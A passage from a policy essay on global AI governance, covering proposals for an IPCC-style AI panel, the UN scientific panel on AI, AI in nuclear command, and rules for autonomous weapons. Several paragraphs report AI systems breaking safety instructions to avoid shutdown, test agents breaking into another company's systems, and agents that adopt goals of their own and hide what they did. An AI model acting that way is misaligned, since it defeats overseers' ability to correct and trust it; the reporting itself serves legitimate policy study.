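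The panel would have three main working groups (C). One would monitor and forecast what AI can do, one would study its effects on society, and one would check which policies work. The panel would do no original research (D), because the authors feared that a body with so many members would be too slow and too political for that. Member states would report regularly on AI in their own countries. Under the proposal, the UN would also explore a separate, leaner research organisation, which could double as a helpdesk for governments without experts of their own.

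Suggestion E concerned voting. Suggestion F was that an AI panel should work faster than the IPCC, which takes five to seven years over each round of reports. Kohler and colleagues wanted each round to take less than five years, with special reports when something unexpected happened. Even that would have been far too slow. If a panel had started work in early 2019, around the release of GPT-2, and reported at the end of 2023, language models would have gone from writing a passable paragraph to passing a bar exam, as GPT-4 could, before the report came out.

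### The case against consensus

The IPCC adopts its reports by consensus, and Kohler and colleagues did not want an AI panel to do the same. Their first reason was that consensus lets a few fairly unimportant members block any finding they dislike, so the report ends up containing only what no member objects to.

Following a 2018 article by Berg and Lidskog, they also wrote that consensus had led the IPCC to describe the climate problem too narrowly and to pay less attention to weak signals of a possible catastrophe. If 85 of 100 scientists expect warming of between two and four degrees, and 15 see a small chance of six, all 100 can sign a statement that gives two to four degrees as the likely range. The statement would not be false, but a minister who read it would not learn that some of the scientists see a small chance of six degrees.

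Kohler and colleagues therefore proposed one vote per country and a qualified majority, meaning a threshold higher than just over half. They gave no figure, but if the threshold were two-thirds and all 193 UN members voted, a text would need 129 votes and 65 states could block it. Under consensus, a single state can block a text. They also rejected a simple majority, which would be 97 votes, because it might weaken the authority of the reports and put off the great powers.

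Voting has a drawback they did not discuss. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Under a two-thirds rule, that bloc could adopt a report on AI against the votes of the United States and the whole EU, and Washington would surely ignore it. Voting would not reliably protect warnings either, because if the panel voted on each passage, 65 governments that found a warning inconvenient could keep it out.

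The IPCC's record is mixed. The range for sea-level rise in its 2007 report left out any future speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published research offered no basis for a number. That fits the criticism, but the 2021 report, which governments also approved by consensus, discussed unlikely and very damaging outcomes such as the collapse of ice sheets. Kohler and colleagues also suggested setting out scientific disagreements in the reports themselves, which would deal with the problem more directly. The 15 scientists in the example would then get their sentence into the report however the panel voted.

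### How the paper treats catastrophe

Kohler and colleagues took the distant future of AI much more seriously than Fischer and Wenger had in their proposal for a hub. They wrote that AI brings extreme opportunities and extreme risks, and cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 40 to 45 years.

That survey supports less than they claimed. Its respondents were 352 researchers who had published at two major conferences. Their answer to what sounds like almost the same question, when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, was more than 120 years. In a 2023 repeat of the survey, the date for machines outperforming people at all tasks moved earlier, to 2047. Such forecasts show that many experts think human-level AI is possible within a lifetime, but they are nearly useless for setting a date.

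The paper is vague about how a catastrophe would happen. It mentions military systems that might interact unpredictably and escalate a conflict nobody wanted, and dictatorships that use AI to watch and manipulate their citizens. It does not explain how a very capable AI system could itself become dangerous. For the long term, it relies on writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, commented on the paper. Extreme risks, the main subject of the July 2026 call for a global compact, are one of several reasons the paper gives for the panel.

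Their most original idea for dealing with such risks, which they gave only one sentence, is a working group to identify possible warning signals of transformative AI. The term means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They gave no examples of signals, but a list drawn up in 2019 would probably have included systems that deceive their testers and systems that help to build their successors. By 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had found that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice, and that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. A list from 2019 would have given governments a reason to react when these things happened, whereas now each new finding leads to another argument about whether it matters.

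### The panel the UN created

The UN later created a scientific panel through a separate process. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the panel to a plan for digital cooperation that the UN Secretary-General published in 2020. An advisory body on AI recommended a panel in September 2024, and governments agreed to one the same month in the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

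The agreement had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's 40 members. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and America's European allies, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. If the appointments had required consensus, those two votes would have blocked the panel.

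There is no evidence that the foraus paper influenced any of this. The United Nations Information Center calls the panel a direct product of the advisory body's recommendation, and the comparison with the IPCC was already common in 2019, when Kohler and colleagues credited it to France's president, Emmanuel Macron. A Kevin Kohler of the United Nations University is one of three people credited with editing and drafting support for the panel's first report. He may be the foraus author, but the report gives only his name and employer. Even if he is, helping with a report in 2026 would not show that the 2019 paper affected the panel's design.

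Governments already had a faster source of advice in the *International AI Safety Report*, which thirty countries that attended the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain had commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led the 96 experts who produced the first edition in January 2025. An update followed in October 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The participating governments, including Switzerland's, nominated advisers who could comment on drafts, but the writers decided the content.

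The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel with the IPCC. In some respects the panel is closer to Bengio's report.

| Design question | Kohler and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries? (A) | All, within the UN | All, within the UN | 30 countries commissioned it |
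| Who writes? (B) | Scientists nominated by governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, proposed by the Secretary-General after an open call and appointed by the General Assembly | 96 experts led by Bengio for the first edition |
| What does it cover? (C) | What AI can do, its effects on society, and policies | Opportunities, risks and impacts, but nothing military | General-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them |
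| Original research? (D) | No | No | No |
| Who decides on the text? (E) | States, by qualified majority | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The writers |
| How often? (F) | In less than five years, plus special reports | Every year, plus thematic briefs | Two editions in 13 months, plus updates |
| Warning signals? (F) | A working group | No such group in the mandate, but the panel may form working groups | Updates between editions |

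### Who decides what the panel writes

Kohler and colleagues expected governments to decide on the reports, so they looked for a voting rule that would stop a few governments from blocking a report. The UN chose a simpler arrangement in which governments don't vote on the text. The panel's 40 members agree on it among themselves, and according to their first report, no member has to endorse every point.

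The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, still reached consensus on strong warnings. Its report concludes that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipina journalist Maria Ressa, was blunter in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He said that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

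The danger that Kohler and colleagues saw in consensus seems to come mostly from consensus among governments, because forty scientists who speak for themselves have less reason to protect a national position. But this is one report, and its summary does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Experts differ most on judgements of this kind, and a consensus text is most likely to omit them.

Governments also have other ways to influence the panel. The General Assembly appoints members for only three years and may decide on the panel's future in its 2027–28 session. The founding resolution provides for staff support within existing UN resources and encourages voluntary donations, so the panel depends partly on donors. As safeguards, the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, and requires donations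 to be public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the first report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection is fair, although the panel was only four months into its work and had little record of independence to show.

### No military AI

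The founding resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. The panel also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

For security researchers this is a serious omission. Kohler and colleagues had named military use as one of the main differences between AI and climate change, and listed strategic stability and accidental escalation among the problems that AI raises. The UN panel can study a chatbot that helps a criminal or an agent that escapes its developers, but not a faulty warning system that pushes two nuclear powers towards war. The UN's only standing body for the scientific assessment of AI therefore cannot examine one of the main routes to catastrophe, the one that CSS and GCSP know best. Governments probably would not have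 agreed to the panel on any other terms, since few of them want 40 foreign scientists assessing their weapons.

### Speed and warning signals

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a body that includes more countries will be slower and less clear about its purpose, and that no single effort could be both representative and quick. It recommended several complementary efforts, with the UN producing periodic reports in which member states are deeply involved. Governments now have something similar, although the UN panel is faster than one might have expected. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

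They reacted even faster to an accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By 21 September the panel had published a brief on the case, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio explained there that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. He said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

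The panel concluded from the case that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which they can put right. Its more worrying conclusion was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. Better passwords offer little protection against such agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

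This is very close to the special reports in suggestion F. The important difference from a working group on warning signals is that the panel chose the case after it had happened. A warning group would decide beforehand which events should cause alarm, so that governments could agree on a response before any company or country had an interest in playing an event down. The panel has the power to set up such a group. Its next brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, published by the UN's innovation network (UNIN) in November 2026, summarises the panel's findings on how countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models themselves. That will interest most of the UN's members more than the escape of an American company's agents, and the panel has to serve both interests because it belongs to all of them.

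### What Switzerland did with the advice

The Franco-Canadian panel that had started the discussion became the Global Partnership on AI. It began in June 2020 with 15 members, not including Switzerland or China. The OECD in Paris provided the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported expert groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. The partnership ran useful projects but never produced a regular global assessment, so it did not become an IPCC for AI. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own work on AI, and Switzerland became a member through its OECD membership.

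Kohler and colleagues had made six recommendations to Switzerland: adopt a federal AI strategy, create a task force to bring AI institutions to Geneva, appoint a technology ambassador, support the partnership, offer Geneva as the seat of its secretariat, and encourage the UN to open an AI research centre and helpdesk there. Two of these researchers returned to the subject in July 2022 in a foraus discussion paper, *Realitycheck der Ambitionen der Schweizer Digitalaussenpolitik* (Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn, 2022), which examined whether Swiss digital foreign policy could live up to its ambitions.

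By then little had come of the advice. The government had a strategy for digital foreign policy and several others that touched on AI, but none devoted to it. The 2022 paper's overview of federal bodies lists no task force for Geneva. Instead of a technology ambassador, the foreign ministry had a new digitalisation division, which had taken over the work of an envoy for cyber policy. The Federal Council had also appointed a special representative for science diplomacy. The partnership's secretariat was in Paris. Switzerland had strongly supported a UN panel on digital cooperation that recommended helpdesks, but neither the panel nor the talks that followed had led to a permanent institution.

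Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn thought that Switzerland lacked the political will to match its foreign minister's aim of making Geneva the world capital of digital governance. They also found a conflict, which the 2019 paper had missed, between Switzerland's political loyalties and its interests as a host. The easiest way to make Geneva more important would be to give more power to organisations already there. China and Russia had long wanted to do this by extending the mandate of the International Telecommunication Union to the internet and AI, but Western governments distrusted the idea, and Switzerland sided with them. Its experience of providing good offices had not prepared it for this conflict, because a mediator can usually avoid taking a position on the subject of the talks.

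The authors saw more room to act in new technologies, where nobody had yet settled who was in charge, and gave their proposed AI panel as an example. They suggested that Switzerland repeat what it had done for private military companies, when it brought governments and other interested parties together early to work out which rules already applied. That process led to the Montreux Document of 2008. A project of this kind needs no treaty, and a small country can start one without the great powers' permission.

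Geneva has since gained a small share of the UN's work on AI. In July 2026 it hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual UN meeting that will alternate between Geneva and New York. The office that coordinates the panel's secretariat is in New York. No member of the panel is listed for Switzerland. Mennatallah El-Assady, a panel member, teaches at ETH Zurich, but ELLIS, the European research network, lists her as representing Egypt. In 2022, Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn warned that Switzerland was competing with countries that help to pay for new UN institutions. In its first report, the panel thanks three governments, those of Germany, Japan and Spain, for their contributions.

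## 2018 to 2024: strategic stability and AI in nuclear command

The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty on conventional arms. Boulanin (2018), in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, called this focus on conventional arms a major blind spot, because AI could also affect nuclear weapons. Jean-Marc Rickli had taken up the subject at GCSP a few months earlier. His article *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability* (Rickli, 2018) discussed future autonomous weapons for a magazine read by Geneva's international civil servants. He developed the nuclear side of the argument in an essay for a book that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2019) published the following May.

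For Rickli, strategic stability requires nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, and rivals who reassure each other that they do not intend to strike first. AI could therefore undermine stability by making a government doubt its own weapons or its rival's intentions.

### From autonomous weapons to war

Rickli expected AI to help attackers by making attacks more effective, more precise and harder to trace to whoever ordered them. This is dangerous because it can give each side in a crisis a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war. If two neighbouring countries each kept 200 armed drones at a few airfields and could shoot down only 50 incoming ones, whichever launched first would destroy most of the other's drones on the ground.

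Cheap autonomous weapons can also help defenders. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues that a defensive weapon should cost less than an offensive one because it does not have to travel far and its makers can design it for a battlefield they know. The war in Ukraine partly supports both views. Along the front, small drones inflict heavy losses on either army when it tries to advance. But on 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries deep inside Russia and hit bombers from Russia's nuclear force. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, presumably because it still had its missiles and submarines. A country that kept most of its warheads on bombers might have reacted differently.

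Rickli also feared that new missiles and "AI advisers", which assess a threat and plan the response, would drastically shorten the time available for responding to a nuclear attack, which he put at around 30 minutes. But AI could lengthen that time as well. If software sorts the sensor data in one minute and human analysts need ten, a president gains nine minutes to think. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a brief by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, acknowledges this but warns that if both sides use the saved time to act faster, neither gains anything, and both may have to leave more decisions to machines.

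Rickli argues that AI also lowers the threshold for using force, because an attack costs less money, needs fewer people and puts more distance between the attackers and the killing. Justin Bronk, a British air-power specialist who wrote another chapter of the SIPRI book, asked whether countries might shoot down uncrewed aircraft more readily, but with less risk of escalation. Weeks later, in June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and one of its commanders said that his forces had spared a crewed plane nearby. President Trump then called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to retaliate, though one incident proves little.

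Armed groups benefit as well. Rickli pointed out that a new technology is expensive to develop but much cheaper once companies sell it, and that copying an algorithm costs almost nothing. During the 2017 battle of Mosul, Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones and killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in a single week. GCSP's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018) notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made and used the nerve agent sarin, so technical difficulty does not always deter such groups. In a volume from armasuisse, the defence procurement office, Marc-André Ryter of the Swiss army's doctrine staff also expected smaller and cheaper systems to create new possibilities for non-state actors.

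The spread of drones to armed groups has less to do with nuclear stability than the rest of the argument does. A militia with drones can kill many people, but it cannot destroy a country's ability to retaliate. It could still cause a nuclear crisis, for example if it attacked a radar station and the victim blamed another nuclear power.

Rickli later widened his subject to military AI in general with *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a chapter written with Mantellassi that opens *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, edited by Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger. The chapter covers military uses of AI and their consequences for international security. It starts from a debate among strategists about whether AI will bring the next military revolution, meaning a change that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. It also cites a forecast that the AI market would be worth US$100 billion by 2025.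 That was far too low, since the chip company Nvidia alone took in about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

### Finding hidden launchers

Rickli thought the greatest short-term danger to nuclear deterrence came from software that combines data from many kinds of sensor. A truck carrying a missile is hard to find because each satellite pass, radar image or intercepted radio signal reveals little by itself. Combining them might show where the truck is and where it is going. Submarines are even harder to find, but Rickli thought that underwater drones might one day follow them. He conceded that the technology was not yet mature, and no government has since publicly shown that it can reliably track another's missile submarines.

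The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group named China as the country that should worry most, because it relies on mobile land-based launchers, whereas the other four recognised nuclear powers depend much more on submarines. This is too simple, because Russia also has well over a hundred mobile launchers, and Britain, which depends entirely on submarines, usually has only one on patrol. If, for illustration, a hostile navy had a 50% chance of finding any given submarine, it would find Britain's one boat half the time. If the United States had ten at sea, the same navy would find all of them about once in 1,000 attempts, provided that finding one did not help it find the next.

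Even a false belief about tracking can do harm, because a government that thinks its launchers are exposed may act on it. Rickli, drawing on Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered such misperceptions the biggest challenge AI then posed to nuclear deterrence. He urged the nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about their AI. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a government that can find its rival's missiles wants to keep this secret so that the rival does not move them, and one that cannot may prefer to leave the rival unsure.

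Rickli's own essay shows how hard it is to judge such programmes from outside. He described Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, but also wrote that no nuclear power was planning autonomous nuclear weapons. Radio hardly reaches a drone crossing an ocean at great depth, so Poseidon must do at least much of its own steering. Russia announced a successful test of Poseidon in October 2025.

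### False alarms and trust in machines

Rickli thought it unlikely that a computer would start a nuclear war by itself, because governments want people to make that decision. He worried more that an algorithm would give those people wrong information. It might have learned from biased data, and its operators could not retrace how it had reached its result. An enemy could also build a copy of the system, find what fools it, and use the same trick on the original. He cited a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous programs, in which one program repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was meant to protect.

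Even a very accurate warning system needs a sceptical operator, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 harmless events a year, such as rocket launches and odd reflections, and wrongly reports 0.1% of them as attacks. It gives one false alarm a year. If the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, false alarms outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to 1, so an attack report is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

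In a crisis, the same alarm is more likely to be real. If the chance of an attack during one tense week is 2%, and the system evaluates about 19 events with roughly a 2% chance of raising a false alarm during the week, then an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. An officer who has rightly dismissed every earlier alarm has only minutes to decide whether this one is real.

A second system helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rate, it would confirm only one in 1,000 of the first system's false alarms, or one every thousand years. In a normal year, an alarm from both systems would then be as likely to be real as false. But designers must rely on simulated attacks because nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange, and two AI systems trained on the same simulations would probably make some of the same mistakes. The Future of Life Institute and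 its co-author therefore recommend backup algorithms trained on different data.

People also tend to trust machines too much. In the Iraq war of 2003, the largely automated Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British and an American jet, and its American crews shot them down, killing three airmen. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm false in 1983, had reason to doubt it, because it showed only five missiles and hardly anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. A modern system might give its operator a fluent explanation along with the alarm, which could make a false one harder to doubt. War-game experiments with language models have since added to this concern.

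The brief also proposes an air gap, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and the systems for warning and advice. This would stop a faulty program from launching a missile, but it would not stop a president from ordering a launch based on the program's mistaken warning or advice.

Keeping AI out of nuclear systems would not be enough either. SIPRI (2025) warns that AI in conventional forces can speed up decisions, bias commanders towards action and threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, raises the possibility that experience could reduce some of these dangers. But operators of nuclear warning systems can gain experience only from false alarms and exercises, and after many quiet years they may just come to trust the machine.

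### Experts from five nuclear powers

From 2022 to 2024, GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group discussed these risks in a dialogue with experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, or P5, and the only countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. The organisers named the project the Normandy P5 Initiative, after a 2019 peace manifesto by Nobel laureates and other thinkers. The experts met four times in person, in Caen and Geneva, and several times online.

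The Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported the project, with occasional extra help from the Swiss foreign ministry and the Normandy region's peace programme. The institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The dialogue began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI in nuclear command, which suited the institute well. GCSP says the organisers devoted the following year to AI because a session on it in December 2023 had gone so well. That may be true, and the institute's interests may also have influenced the choice.

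In June and August 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the organisers consulted the five countries' disarmament diplomats in Geneva, among them Li Song of China and Andrey Belousov of Russia, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022). The group's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* (2023) records that by July 2023, 24 experts from the five countries had commented on drafts of a list of ways to reduce nuclear risk. Political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and academics attended the last meeting, in December 2024.

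Russian experts came to Geneva in December 2023 for what the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) calls a "rare independent initiative". Their attendance was an achievement, given that Moscow had rejected Switzerland as a go-between in 2022. But a neutral host was evidently not essential, since the group had also met in Caen, in France, a nuclear-armed NATO member.

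At the December 2023 meeting, the experts worried about over-confidence in AI, manipulation of early-warning systems and AI systems that work against each other. They recommended a joint declaration that a human will always remain "in the loop" for nuclear command, and wanted the five governments to add AI to the agenda of their official talks, according to GCSP's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023).

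Six months later the experts were gloomier. At an online meeting summarised in GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they noted that the five governments had been unable to agree even on a general declaration of human responsibility. The governments were reluctant to discuss the matter at all, partly because of secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was still immature, and denial that it carried any risk. The most useful point in GCSP's summaries of the dialogue is the experts' warning about a loophole in any promise to keep humans in charge. A government could keep that promise, but AI could still shape the decision if the staff who brief the leader used it to prepare the briefing.

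Three documents came out of the final meeting, and they differ slightly. In GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts advise against using neural networks in any military system, especially a nuclear one, because they are unpredictable. They also say that armed forces using older, rule-based AI for advice should check it against another source. The brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group is more permissive, allowing "probabilistic" AI, a term that normally includes neural networks, even for detecting threats, as long as there is a second source. A total ban was unrealistic in any case, because by 2024 armies were already using neural networks to recognise targets in drone footage.

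The brief is more ambitious about institutions than GCSP's summary. It proposes an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command and a ban on cyberattacks against other countries' nuclear command systems. GCSP's summary contains neither proposal, and states that the experts had expressed conflicting views and that it "is not a consensus document". The summary does recommend regular inspections of AI in nuclear systems, a channel for communicating quickly when such a system malfunctions, and joint guidelines against AI that could start a pre-emptive strike automatically.

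The documents also differ on transparency. GCSP's summary calls it critical, whereas the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes it as an ideal that is hard to put into practice, because governments would have to verify each other's claims. The Strategic Foresight Group's position is more realistic for now, because software is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count. A government can change its software the day after inspectors leave.

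### Official promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France had made a promise of this kind in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they promised human control over every action critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons, and over carrying it out. Their wording covers at least part of the loophole, since a warning or a briefing informs the decision.

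China joined the United States in a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Taken literally, the statement does not cover the warning systems and briefings that lead up to a decision, so it would allow a president to order a launch after two minutes with an AI-written summary.

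The statement was still useful because it gave diplomats wording to build on without requiring either side to give up a weapon. But Biden had only two months left in office, and little has followed. The official talks among the five powers seemed the natural place to continue. They began with a conference in London in 2009, and officials were still meeting in Riyadh in February 2024, according to documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In December 2024, GCSP's experts hoped that a new expert group attached to these talks would take up AI.

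In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a more modest appeal, asking the five powers to consider a joint statement supporting "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to prevent unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. The statement was proposed for the NPT review conference that opened in April, but that conference failed. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that on 29 April a senior Chinese official, Sun Xiaobo, said China had no interest in the strategic stability talks that the United States had proposed, and that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking.

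In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) warned that countries were bringing AI into nuclear operations while other nuclear dangers were growing. The Arms Control Association, which he directs, says the major nuclear powers are not holding any talks on how to implement or enforce human control.

### What unofficial talks can achieve

Unofficial talks can take place when official ones cannot, because they don't commit any government to anything. A Russian and an American can try out an idea without either government having to defend it, and can better understand what the other side fears. It helps if the participants have access to people in power. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, has organised unofficial nuclear talks among American, British and French experts since 2009. Most participants are former senior officials, some are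 serving officials, and the group publishes a consensus statement. Those three countries are allies, and an agreed text is worth more, but much harder to get, when China and Russia take part.

Such talks have influenced governments before. In the 1960s, American scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings with Soviet colleagues, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. American leaders put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, and he rejected it, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. Historians have since traced part of the change to Soviet scientists who had taken the argument home. They could trace it because participants spoke about the meetings, archives opened and the idea had at first been unwelcome in Moscow.

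By that standard, the promise of human control is poor evidence for the influence of the Normandy P5 Initiative. Three of the five governments had made it 16 months before the experts held their first session on AI in nuclear command, and Biden and Xi made theirs three weeks before the final roundtable. The experts may have helped to keep the subject under discussion in Beijing or Moscow, but nobody has shown that they did.

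Some of the experts' smaller proposals would be easier to trace. They suggested adding AI to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five governments have already produced together. If the governments did so, the experts' published summary would show that they had proposed it earlier, and the officials who drafted the new entries could say whether they had used the summary. The five governments would also have to agree on what they mean by human control. In 2026 the Arms Control Association could still find no agreed definitions for the use of AI in nuclear operations. By then the Strategic Foresight Group had moved on to a report on extreme AI risks.

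## 2021 to 2026: rules for autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments find autonomous weapons easier to discuss than nuclear command, and have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has led these discussions since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, and by December 2021 they had endorsed 11 broad principles but no new rules. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states, said the outcome of the experts' latest session "disappointed us deeply".

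Nobody in these talks disputes that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. States disagree about whether this is enough. During the long talks, GCSP published several answers. One relied on armies' own existing instructions, another on a promise among European states, and a third on workshops about ethical principles. In 2024 GCSP itself called for a treaty.

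### Rules of engagement for machines

Rules of engagement are instructions on when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. Military lawyers usually draft them, and soldiers often carry a short version on a card. They can be stricter than the law. For example, an army may lawfully bomb retreating enemy soldiers, but a government that hopes for a ceasefire can forbid it.

Vestner's *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) examined how AI would affect strategy, doctrine, plans, rules of engagement and orders. Vestner expected the biggest early change in planning, because software can work through far more options than staff who are short of time. He thought formal orders would hardly matter for controlling machines, since programming and operators' inputs would replace them. He recommended using rules of engagement to decide what an AI system may do on a particular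 mission.

He gave his reasons more fully in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Rules of engagement can combine legal limits with political and ethical ones. Lawyers can write different rules for each system and mission, and commanders with the right authority can change them as events unfold.

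Suppose an army wants to use six drones to destroy rocket launchers in a valley with one village. Vestner mentions all the kinds of limit in the following rules, though the numbers are only an illustration:

- The drones may search an area of ten by six kilometres for 40 minutes, but may not attack within one kilometre of the village.
- They may attack rocket launchers and nothing else.
- Each operator supervises two drones and has 20 seconds to cancel an attack.
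- If a drone detects something unexpected, such as people beside a launcher, it holds its fire and alerts the operator. The operator must then ask the brigade commander, who has to consult a lawyer.
- If the recognition software changes, lawyers review it before the next mission.

After 25 minutes, a drone finds a launcher 700 metres from the village. It is not allowed to attack, and the operator cannot permit it to. The brigade commander could change the limit, but may prefer to wait until the launcher moves. After 40 minutes all six drones must stop, even if one has just found another launcher in an empty field. Human control here consists of instructions that an investigator can later compare with what happened.

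However, the rules can't ensure that the software identifies targets correctly. If it mistakes a timber lorry on an empty road for a launcher, the drone can destroy the lorry without breaking any of the rules. The American engineer Mary Cummings worries most about this kind of unreliability.

The rules also depend on the machine obeying its commands. Vestner wrote in 2021 that experience had not shown machines to be inherently prone to disobey commands. That view is still reasonable for a drone whose software prevents it from firing outside certain coordinates. It is less safe for AI agents built on language models, which receive many of their limits as written instructions and do not always follow them, as the UN's scientific panel found. An army that used such agents would need to enforce the area and time limits with a separate mechanism that the agents could not alter.

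Vestner was more worried about speed. He warned that AI could accelerate a war until people could no longer follow it, which might lead to unintended escalation. In this scenario, people lose control even though every machine works as instructed. He also saw a danger in letting AI manage the rules of engagement, because the rules might become so numerous and change so quickly that officers lost track of who could use force against whom.

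Rules of engagement give an enemy little reassurance, because armies often keep them secret and a government can loosen them quickly. Vestner presented them as a way to carry out international law and national policy. They work best in that role, so they could make a treaty practical but cannot replace one.

### A promise within the OSCE

In *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, Nadibaidze (2022) called for governments to reassure one another directly. She proposed that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all European countries, adopt a political declaration on human control over the use of force. Nadibaidze was a doctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, and her essay had shared first prize in a competition for students and recent graduates supported by GCSP and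 a university in Moscow.

She thought talk of future "killer robots" distracted people from weapons already in service. Air-defence systems, for instance, automate so much that their operators have less real control over each target. Every time an army uses such a system, this reduced control becomes a little more normal, although no government has ever decided that it should.

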